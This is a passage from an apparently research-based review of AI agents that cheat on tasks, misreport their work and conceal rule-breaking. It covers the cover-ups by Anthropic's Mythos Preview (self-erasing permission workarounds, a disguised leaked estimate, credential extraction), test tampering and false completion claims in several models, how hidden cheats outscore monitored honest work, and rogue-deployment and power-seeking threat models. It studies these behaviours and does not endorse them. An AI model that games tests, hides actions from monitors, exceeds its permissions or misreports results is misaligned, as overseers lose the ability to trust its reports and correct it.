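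Their method also misses successful deceptions, because it only counts cases where a programmer objects, and a programmer who believes a false report has no reason to object. Nor does it count problems that a programmer notices and quietly fixes.

The number of complaints per message from programmers fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of the complaints. One possible explanation is that training has improved the agents' code, which is easy to test, more than their honesty or adherence to instructions. Violated instructions were also more common in complaints about agents run from a command line (49%) than in complaints about agents in a code editor (32%). Programmers tend to hand over larger pieces of work on the command line and to supervise more closely in an editor, though the two groups also used different agents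 for different kinds of work.

Other researchers searched 8,600 coding sessions for more serious misconduct, whether or not the user had complained. Some sessions came from their own work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied over a quarter of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, so the two results are not fully independent. The researchers used an AI judge to detect agents that weakened a review or monitoring process without permission, and a second model to generate arguments against each severe finding and filter out false alarms. They found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and in 1.8% the agent had severely overstated its success.

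A case could count as severe because of its consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use, or because the misconduct was especially blatant. An agent could be counted as overstating its success without lying deliberately. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one user, possibly because that user had given the agents unusually detailed rules about reviewing code. Agents can only break a review rule if they have been given one, so the 1.9% figure depends heavily on whose sessions are in the collection.

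In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. About 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 matched their search terms. An AI model narrowed these down to 183,420, and a stronger one scored each of those from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

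Almost three quarters of the incidents (516) received exactly 5. That score requires clear evidence and means that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. But it also means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was fairly minor or there were some doubts about credibility. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking them.

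Some of the screenshots could be fake or lack important context. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the AI scorer to be conservative and compared it with two human experts on 52 posts. The scorer agreed with the experts' consensus slightly more than the experts had agreed with each other. This supports the scoring, but neither the experts nor the AI could always tell what had happened before or after the part a user posted.

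The 698 incidents cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations X users had with AI systems in those months or how many incidents they did not post about. Dividing 698 by the 183,420 suspicious posts would only give the share of those posts that counted as incidents, which depends mostly on the search terms and the first filter.

The change over time is more informative. The researchers found 319 incidents in the last month, 4.9 times as many as the 65 in the first. Suspicious posts grew by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so a general increase in complaints cannot explain most of the growth. Wider use of agents might explain it, or people might have begun posting better evidence. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the number of incidents could have risen this much without any change in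 the rate of misbehaviour per task.

### Why the figures differ

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs but did something seriously objectionable in only 0.25% of OpenAI's coding tasks, about a 50-fold difference. Part of the reason is surely that AISI's tasks were harder. An agent has little use for a shortcut when it can finish its task the normal way, as it can with many everyday coding tasks. AISI's models were also hacking, so they had the tools and permission to attack at least some systems.

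The two organisations also counted different things. Searching the internet for a solution could count as cheating in AISI's tests, but few programmers would object strongly if an agent did the same while fixing their code. Definitions matter just as much within a single dataset. Of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, about four in ten led to a complaint of some kind, but only about one in 1,900 involved damage that was hard to reverse.

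The model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the task, so neither 12.6% nor 0.25% applies to every use. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to make routine changes to a program. AISI's figure and METR's 16% are better warnings for anyone giving it a problem at the edge of its abilities, where a wrong answer is hard to recognise.

Some of the people counting incidents could also detect more misconduct than others. AISI had the full record of each run and knew the rules of every task. A programmer may see only a final message, and the researchers who searched X saw only what people chose to share. Better detection raises the measured rate even if the agents behave the same way, so an organisation that looks carefully can appear to have worse agents than one that does not.

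A low rate of misbehaviour could mean that models have learned to evade detection, so METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less of it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. Telling whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

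## Did the models know they were breaking the rules?

METR's overreach scale counts only what an agent did knowingly. That can be hard to judge, because a model that misreads a rule can leave behind the same files as one that understands the rule and breaks it. Clearer instructions might fix the misreading but would do little about deliberate rule-breaking.

Researchers can most easily establish whether the rule was in the model's context, meaning the text available to it while it worked. But a model can overlook a line in its context. A mention of the rule in the model's own reasoning before it breaks the rule is stronger evidence, although models often act without writing any relevant reasoning. Researchers can also look for signs that the model's internal activity represented an action as a violation while the model was taking it. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model wrote, but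 its reliability is limited by how well researchers can interpret the activity. None of this can show that a model feels guilty or is aware of anything in the way a person is.

### Two ways to read a model's internal activity

A model turns each word or part of a word it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two main tools to interpret Mythos Preview's activations.

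One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into many simpler patterns called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Anthropic trained it on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to write. They then give it a label, such as "strategic manipulation", which is an interpretation that another researcher might not have chosen.

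The other tool, an activation verbalizer, turns activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the company trains one using three copies of a language model. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The third, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to recreate the original activation. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry some information about the activation, but it does not have to be true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

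Both tools show what a model represents, but not whether this affects what it does. Researchers can test that by strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model is working, which they call steering, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### The two cover-ups

The tools' most striking results came from the two cover-ups during Anthropic's internal use of early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked the file permissions it needed and got around this with code that erased itself.

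While the model was planning this, features associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active. The verbalizer's descriptions conveyed growing excitement, with phrases such as "This is the EXPLOIT CHAIN!" On their own, these signals show only that the model represented its code as the kind attackers write. Similar signals would presumably appear if a security company had legitimately asked for such code.

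The clean-up is more revealing because the internal evidence contradicts the model's code comment, which presented the step as tidying. As the model ran the clean-up commands, features relating to strategic manipulation became active, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The output also described a plan to keep the file's original lines and add only a few that looked innocuous. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that set off the workaround.

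In the other cover-up, the model submitted a leaked number as its own estimate. Anthropic found no concerning features active when the model wrote the over-broad database query that exposed the number, which suggests that the model wasn't looking for the answer. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. Another, labelled "point of no return", became active when the model noted that it had the data. The verbalizer's descriptions included "I cannot undo seeing this information", then shifted towards accepting the situation and carrying on.

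The model then reasoned in writing that it had not meant to see the answer. This seems to have been true, but features related to rationalising theft and to "just following orders" were active as it wrote this. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model treated its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, though two feature labels are weak evidence for that. The evidence is much stronger for the next step, when the model widened its confidence interval. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output mentioned the need to avoid appearing to know the true value.

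The query therefore looks accidental, but the concealment looks deliberate. The model was explicitly told not to read the records, it reasoned about how its answer would look, and its internal activity fitted that reasoning. Even without the internal evidence, the wider interval would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because a model that thought it was allowed to use the number would have had no reason to disguise it.

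It is unlikely that the model broke the rules because it thought these sessions were tests and saw no harm in doing so. Anthropic did find signs that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so, but mostly in artificial scenarios. Both cover-ups came from internal use of Claude Code, and in 465 transcripts of such use, the verbalizer indicated an unstated suspicion in only seven of the model's roughly 2,700 turns. Anthropic does not report this check for the two sessions themselves.

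Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* concluded from the internal evidence that the model knew exactly what it was doing. That is a fair reading of the disguised interval, but it would go too far as a description of the model's rule-breaking in general.

### Cases where the signals point both ways

In most of the transgressions Anthropic examined, the model took an unwanted step without much apparent reflection and didn't hide it. In one case, a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the verbalizer's output described the approach as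 risky. According to Anthropic, neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, though both suggested that it represented them as possibly unsafe or out of bounds.

Anthropic also found features for persisting after a failure and for switching to a fallback method, and features that grew more active as the model made progress. It speculates that the model's drive to complete the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. That would suggest the model noticed the risk and continued because the task was nearly finished, rather than planning from the start to break the rules.

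When a safety check blocked the model from starting a process with raised permissions, the two tools' results seemed to conflict. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active as the model planned its way around the block, although its text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, because the task required raised permissions and the user would make the final decision about them. Anthropic's explanation is that the model may have represented its actions as getting around a check without believing they were wrong.

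In a third case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Transformer wrote that the model went ahead with an action it perceived as shameful. But few people would think it shameful to empty files they had been told to delete, so the label may be too strong for what the feature detects. If the feature can become active over something so harmless, its activation isn't good evidence of wrongdoing in other cases.

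Steering gave another reason not to treat an active feature as a motive. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code in the transcript of the search for credentials, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Strengthening the feature should have made the search more likely if the feature had been driving it. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, because the model no longer considered the risky method and tried ordinary ones. In some other transcripts, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic thinks such features carry both the idea of the forbidden action and a negative association with it, so an active feature can contribute to either taking the action or refusing it.

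Anthropic ran further experiments on actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files without permission. It cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to do damage when it wrote out its reasoning first. Strengthening patterns associated with calm made it reason less and do more damage, while strengthening frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. This suggests that many reckless actions happen because the model doesn't stop to consider the risk, even if it already represents the risk in some way.

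### How far to trust the readings

The evidence for knowing concealment comes from only two transcripts, which Anthropic selected because they were unusually worrying. They show that a model can knowingly hide what it did, but not what share of rule-breaking is deliberate. Anthropic describes no steering experiment on either transcript, so it is unclear whether the patterns it found caused the concealment.

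Feature labels are a known weakness of the method. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview of the field, reports that different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" may be just as broad.

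The verbalizer can produce false descriptions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. It also tested the verbalizer on a model trained to have a hidden motivation. An investigator with the tool discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it.

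Outside researchers found a more worrying problem, which is that an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes their experiments with verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Before the main training, a verbalizer learns from examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about a text. The researchers asked Claude for false statements instead. With the resulting verbalizer, reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% normally, yet 99.3% of the verbalizer's claims did not fit the text. Even for the normal verbalizer, only 7.6% of claims fit.

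The same researchers got a more encouraging result when they had Claude work a love of ancient Carthage into the verbalizer's examples. Training removed the sentiment almost completely, so a verbalizer doesn't simply repeat whatever is in its examples. Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 was also much better than theirs. Its claims about themes fitted the text 64% of the time, compared with only 24% for its claims about details. This supports Anthropic's practice of looking for themes. "Concealment" is a theme, so the readings from the cover-ups are probably more reliable than the quoted phrases, which shouldn't be taken as a transcript of the model's thoughts. However, these percentages measure only whether a claim matches the text. Nobody has an independent record of what a model was "thinking" to check the other claims against.

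The problem is greatest where a model wrote nothing about its purpose. In two training records, one with a false label about macros and one with a deleted test file, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader that the model's text never mentioned. In the deleted-file record, the descriptions for about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests. Under the model's instructions, most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so it is not surprising that it represented a grader. Researchers using the sparse autoencoder found a feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic attributes the lack of a grader feature to the tool's limits. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden awareness affected what the model did in either case.

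If the sparse autoencoder can miss something that was there, the lack of concerning features during the over-broad query is also weaker evidence that the query was an accident. It probably was one, but the autoencoder might have lacked a feature for deliberate snooping.

Anthropic has since made such tools more central to its safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But as of December 2026, the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

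### Testing knowledge with matched tasks

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide what the agent gets to read. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of simulated office and computing tasks, such as exporting data or granting someone access. The two versions of a task differ in one fact that determines whether an important action is allowed. For example, a ticket might show that the owner approved the action in only one version. The researchers call a violation "informed" if the agent had already read this fact when it took the forbidden action.

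The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can run and inspect because their developers publish the numbers that make up each model. An AI judge then compared each agent's final report with the simulation's log of what happened.

| Model | Violations after reading the decisive fact | False reports after an informed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
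| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The model that broke the rule most often was the most honest about it afterwards. Multiplying the rate of rule-breaking by the rate of dishonesty about it gives a rough estimate of how often an agent did both, which is about 2% of runs for Muse and 1% or less for the others. Because the two rates vary so differently between models, a low rate of violations is little help in predicting whether a model will admit to the ones it commits.

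Before making a false report, an agent often asked for permission to take the forbidden action, as if it had not already taken it. When the request was denied, the agent reported that it had been unable to complete the task. In 1,081 informed violations, 70% of the reports that followed such a request were false, compared with 8% of the others. The difference is partly due to Muse, which made many such requests and lied in about 70% of cases whether it made one or not. Within comparable tasks and models, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a request.

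An agent might misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a true log of its actions just before it wrote its report. Among runs with a late request for permission, the share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting can explain at most a small part of them. The model might still have been continuing the story it began in its request, without considering whether to deceive anyone, but the log in front of it contradicted that story.

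They also trained a simple statistical test to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was about to take an unauthorised action. Just before the action, the test flagged 84% to 98% of violations but only 7% to 14% of cases in which the same action was allowed, so it was detecting more than the type of action. In a separate experiment, an attacker forged the user's signature on an instruction, and the test flagged nothing until the researchers adjusted it. They conclude that the test detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised.

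Monitors that read only text predicted coming violations about as well at this point, so the agent's internal activity added little. Internal activity was more useful for predicting a false report when the researchers had told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning.

The researchers also changed the agent's internal activity for a single step whenever the test raised an alarm. In Gemma-4, this prevented most violations at that step, but 70% of the prevented violations occurred within the next six turns anyway. A random slip would not recur so reliably, although a lasting misunderstanding of the rule might.

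Fayyazi and colleagues call the misreports "knowing" because the facts were in the agent's context and a reminder hardly helped. This is stronger evidence than most real incidents provide, since nobody can rerun those sessions with one fact changed. But the tools were simulated, the models were much smaller than those in METR's study, and about one in ten of the reports that the judge labelled false were not false. The researchers also looked at older company models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a customer service test. These models made 227 forbidden changes, and before 26% of these, they told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. They never did this before the 667 permitted changes. The paper treats these statements as fabrications, but some may have been honest errors. A model that gets a booking date wrong could misinform the customer and break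 the policy because of that one mistake.

### Did they mean to deceive?

AISI is more cautious about intent, and its definition of cheating does not require it. Help Net Security reported this as a belief that the models are not trying to deceive anyone, which is somewhat stronger than what AISI wrote. The models often wrote no reasoning about their cheating, and AISI thinks the ones that later said it was allowed may have misunderstood the rules.

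Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation for many of AISI's cases. A model that has permission to hack some systems but not others can easily confuse the two, and searching the internet for a solution may not look like an offence. However, a lack of written reasoning does not show that a model was unaware of the rule. Opus 4.7, for example, decides for each action how much reasoning to write, if any. Misunderstanding also cannot explain the cases where AISI saw models explicitly consider whether something would be cheating and then do it anyway.

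Motivated reasoning, or arguing towards the conclusion one wants, falls between an honest mistake and a deliberate lie. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes later incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning would fit the model that argued its way to deleting a test file, and perhaps the one that seemed to consider its way around the safety check legitimate. In such cases the model has the rule in its context, and its internal activity may even represent the action as a violation, but its reasoning includes an argument that the rule does not apply.

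Intending to deceive a user about one task is also different from having a hidden goal. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Anthropic said it was "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview's concerning actions were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means and did not serve an unrelated hidden goal. The internal evidence from the two cover-ups is consistent with this. The signs of secrecy in it concern how the model had edited a file and where it had got a number.

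## Why do capable models cheat and conceal it?

The most common explanation is that training rewards cheating and concealment, because some cheats pass the checks used to score tasks. The main alternative is that models misbehave to serve lasting goals of their own, such as gaining power. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits the first explanation, but an agent whose only goal is to finish its task can still do serious harm.

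### How training can reward a cheat

A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt the same problem several times, then reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a very hard programming problem. Fifteen are honest and fail, and in the sixteenth the model tampers with the test and passes. Training then reinforces only the tampering. If the problem were easy and 12 honest attempts passed too, training would mostly reinforce honest work.

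A model can learn to cheat without wanting the reward, or even knowing about it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that in general we should expect models to have whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. If reports that admitted to cheating scored lower, training would also select for a habit of leaving awkward facts out of reports.

This also helps explain why companies haven't simply trained the behaviour away. As 80,000 Hours points out, models also get more chances to fool the checker as companies train them on work that is harder to check.

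### A worked example

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Honest work passes a check with probability p. Cheating would pass the check with probability q, but a monitor or a person catches it with probability d. A pass earns one point, while a failure or a caught cheat earns nothing. On average, honest work earns p points and cheating earns q(1 − d), so cheating earns more when q(1 − d) is greater than p.

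| Situation | p | q | d | Honest work earns | Cheating earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, open cheat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Hard task, open cheat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Medium task, open cheat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Medium task, hidden cheat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The same cheat earns less than honest work on the easy task and more on the hard task. Even if the monitor caught 80% of cheats, cheating on the hard task would still earn 0.16, compared with 0.10 for honest work. On an impossible task p is zero, so any cheat with some chance of success earns more than honest work. On the medium task, honest work earns more than an open cheat but less than a hidden one.

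Penalizing the cheats that the monitor catches deters open cheating more than hidden cheating. With a one-point penalty for each cheat caught, cheating earns q(1 − d) − d. On the medium task, the open cheat then falls from 0.40 to −0.10, well below honest work, but the hidden cheat falls only from 0.72 to 0.62, which is still more than honest work earns. The penalty therefore raises the advantage of hiding a cheat from 0.32 to 0.72. A penalty above 2.2 points would make the hidden cheat earn less than honest work too, unless the model found a better way to hide it. This calculation leaves out the honest work that monitors sometimes flag, which large penalties would also punish.

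### Harder tasks, more cheating

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested how the difficulty of training problems affects cheating. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, cheats came to outnumber correct answers in all ten training runs. When easier problems raised that starting figure to 49%, this happened in only six of ten runs, and on average about 70 training steps later. With so few runs, luck may explain part of the difference between ten and six, but the statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger.

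Difficulty also matters after training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models puzzles such as Wordle, along with files containing a hidden solution and a bug the models could exploit. When they made the puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses, most of the models cheated more often. On one programming task that METR had made difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to METR's report, as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

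An impossible task is the extreme case. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, gave the model a programming task that could not be done. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on any of Apollo's other tests for covert action.

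The models therefore lied when they could not succeed honestly, as the worked example would predict. But the example cannot explain why the rate rose from 7% to 29%, because the task was equally impossible for all three models. Something about GPT-5.5 or its training must have changed, and OpenAI does not identify the change in its system card.

Greater ability alone does not explain the cheating either. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced coding tasks whose tests no correct program can pass, so every pass must be a cheat, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) used the same kind of task on three newer Anthropic models and found no such pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%) by cheating, while the stronger Opus 5.5 did so on five of 180 and the weaker Haiku 5.5 on two of 120.

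### Habit or calculation?

The worked example might suggest that a model weighs its chances before it cheats, and some of Ghosh's results fit that. Sonnet passed 22 of 60 impossible tasks by cheating. That number fell to eight when its instructions included a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to six when the sentence said only that the session was recorded.

However, a plain instruction not to write special code for the tests worked best, leaving only one cheat even though it mentioned no reviewer or recording. None of these sentences hurt Sonnet's performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. So the model cheated much less once someone told it that the shortcut was unwanted, whether or not anyone would check.

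Roth and colleagues also found that rules against cheating reduced it in all five models but did not eliminate it. Raising the stakes made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when told they would be punished for losing or replaced if they failed. An agent that simply calculated its rewards should have cheated more. It seems more likely that training incentives leave a model with habits, which it follows without working out whether they help in a particular case.

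Researchers have begun to look for what triggers cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, and used the stories to find a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, this pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before a cheat and faded afterwards. Weakening it reduced cheating on one impossible task from 97% to 39% of runs. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

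This does not hold for every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating. Ghosh found that the Claude models usually cheated early, in 16 of 55 cases before running any tests. They could read the faulty test at the start, so they may not have needed repeated failures to learn that an honest solution would not pass.

A successful cheat can also make the next one more likely without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70% of agents that had seen the checker accept a cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the conversation in which the agent had learned what the checker would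 accept.

### Where the concealment comes from

Wong and colleagues also tried penalising the cheats that a realistic monitor caught. Most training runs still ended in cheating, and the models learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. The researchers then simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random, so that no kind of cheat was more likely than another to escape detection. These simulated monitors matched or outperformed realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, compared with about 0.8 for a cheat.

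*hacktrace* (2026) shows again how much the quality of detection matters. When the penalty relied on a crude detector, 46% of the passing attempts in a later stage of training were cheats. With a better detector, the figure was 1.5%.

Penalties can work well, though. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected cheats kept cheating low and let the model's real performance keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. This fits the worked example, because the researchers could check to some extent during training whether the model had really solved the problem. A model gains little from hiding a cheat if the penalty depends on what it did, but companies can rarely check real, open-ended work that reliably.

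There is little direct evidence of this mechanism in the most advanced models. The clearest case is probably the false label about macros in the training records of Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic does not report whether the label raised the model's score.

Some concealment may arise without any penalty. When Ghosh asked the Claude models for a final report, they admitted all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention any of their 52, mostly because they wrote nothing to the user. If training doesn't reward a model for volunteering bad news, it stays silent by default. This silence is a milder fault than GPT-5.5's false claims to have finished, and apparently easier to fix, since a user can ask for a report. Asking may not be enough with other models. According to Forkast, a trade publication, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating in summaries for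 users, although its chain of thought described the same actions as cheating.

### How cheating spreads to other misconduct

Learning to cheat may also make a model deceptive, even if training never rewarded the deception itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests during training. Its deception about tools increased as training went on, while a comparison model's decreased.

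In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would have led the firm to expand the model's role. Misconduct in these tests rose as the model learned to cheat. There was no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

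The model's instructions about cheating strongly affected its other behaviour. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never cheated. This may be because a model that cheats against the rules also learns to be the kind of agent that breaks rules, which it doesn't learn when cheating is allowed.

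But beliefs about cheating are not easy to control. Jose and Stastny also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking favorably. The model then wrote approvingly of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. They also note that another group found no measurable benefit from the more permissive instructions. Both studies used tests designed to bring out misconduct, so they show that cheating can spread, but not how far it has spread in the products people use.

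While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed some cheating loosely similar to the more serious incidents its staff later encountered, but it could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real use. The model got around network limits in training with the same method it used when a simulated user told it to escape from a sealed-off computer. This does not prove that training taught it the method, since a capable model might find the same weakness twice.

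### Finishing the task or gaining power

The alternative explanation is that models pursue goals that outlast the task. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) helps test this by measuring separately whether a model prefers power when it has no task and whether it seeks power to complete one.

It is hard to infer a model's motive from good performance in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of model that would all do well and could behave identically during training. A "fitness-seeker" cares about scoring well, or about something close to it. A "schemer" scores well only because this helps it gain long-term power for some other purpose. A "kludge" has a collection of narrow habits that happen to earn high scores, such as writing the expected answers into a program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via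 Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds that a model guided by its beliefs about the grader typically behaves just like one that wants what its developers want.

METR and Anthropic both reported that the known incidents look much more like attempts to finish a task than attempts to gain lasting power. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for more ambitious misconduct before giving it to staff. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or smuggle out a copy of itself. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction it had received.

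The pattern of cheating is some evidence against a hidden plan. An agent that wanted long-term power would have good reason to behave well on small tasks, because faking a speed test gains it almost nothing and could lead its developers to retrain it. But current agents may be too careless for this to be strong evidence, and an agent with a hidden plan that behaved perfectly would not appear among the known incidents.

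However, when testers gave Mythos Preview a made-up record in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. This suggests that its good behaviour depends partly on what it appears to have done so far, though it does not show that the model would start such sabotage itself.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that misalignment in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and tests. It considers models with this drive notably safer than schemers but still a cause for substantial concern.

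### Why an ordinary task can lead to a grab for resources

An agent can have a use for power without valuing it for its own sake. Extra computing power lets it try more solutions, and a password or an open network connection can remove whatever is blocking it. 80,000 Hours notes that agents usually have to finish a task before their computing budget runs out, and considers this the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

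Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a hard task, and honest work succeeds 20% of the time. Unauthorised computing power would raise this to 60%, but the company catches the agent 30% of the time, and a caught agent gets nothing. Taking the computing power then gives an average reward of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for staying within the limits. The agent might still do the task itself honestly. Weakening a monitor would also help the agent, by lowering its chance of being caught for anything else it did.

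Philosophers and computer scientists have long discussed a general version of this argument, called instrumental convergence, which holds that some things, such as resources and freedom of action, are useful for almost any goal. In a mathematical result published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Since being shut down removes nearly all options, many agents would resist it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this theorem does not establish that AI systems would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

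That criticism matters for the more extreme forecasts. A resource can be useful for a task without being worth the effort or the risk, and an agent that only wants to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep extra machines running afterwards. But a small rogue deployment requires much less than a general drive for power. An agent that ran short of computing power, had its user's permissions and expected nobody to look would have enough reason to start one. An agent doing open-ended work, such as improving a product for months, also has more reason to keep extra machines, because the task never clearly ends.

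Although Mythos Preview behaved better on average than its predecessors, Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest misalignment risk of any Anthropic model so far. People give a capable agent harder tasks and more access, and watch it less closely, so even a rare shortcut can do more damage.

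## Why did METR judge that the danger was still limited?

METR based its reassurance on the agents' limited abilities rather than on good behaviour. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR wrote that the agents lacked "sufficient capability" to hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined shutdown effort.

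METR's case for this limit amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. To hide a large rogue deployment from a company that is looking for it, or to keep it running, an agent has to get a long series of steps right, with little chance to recover from a mistake.
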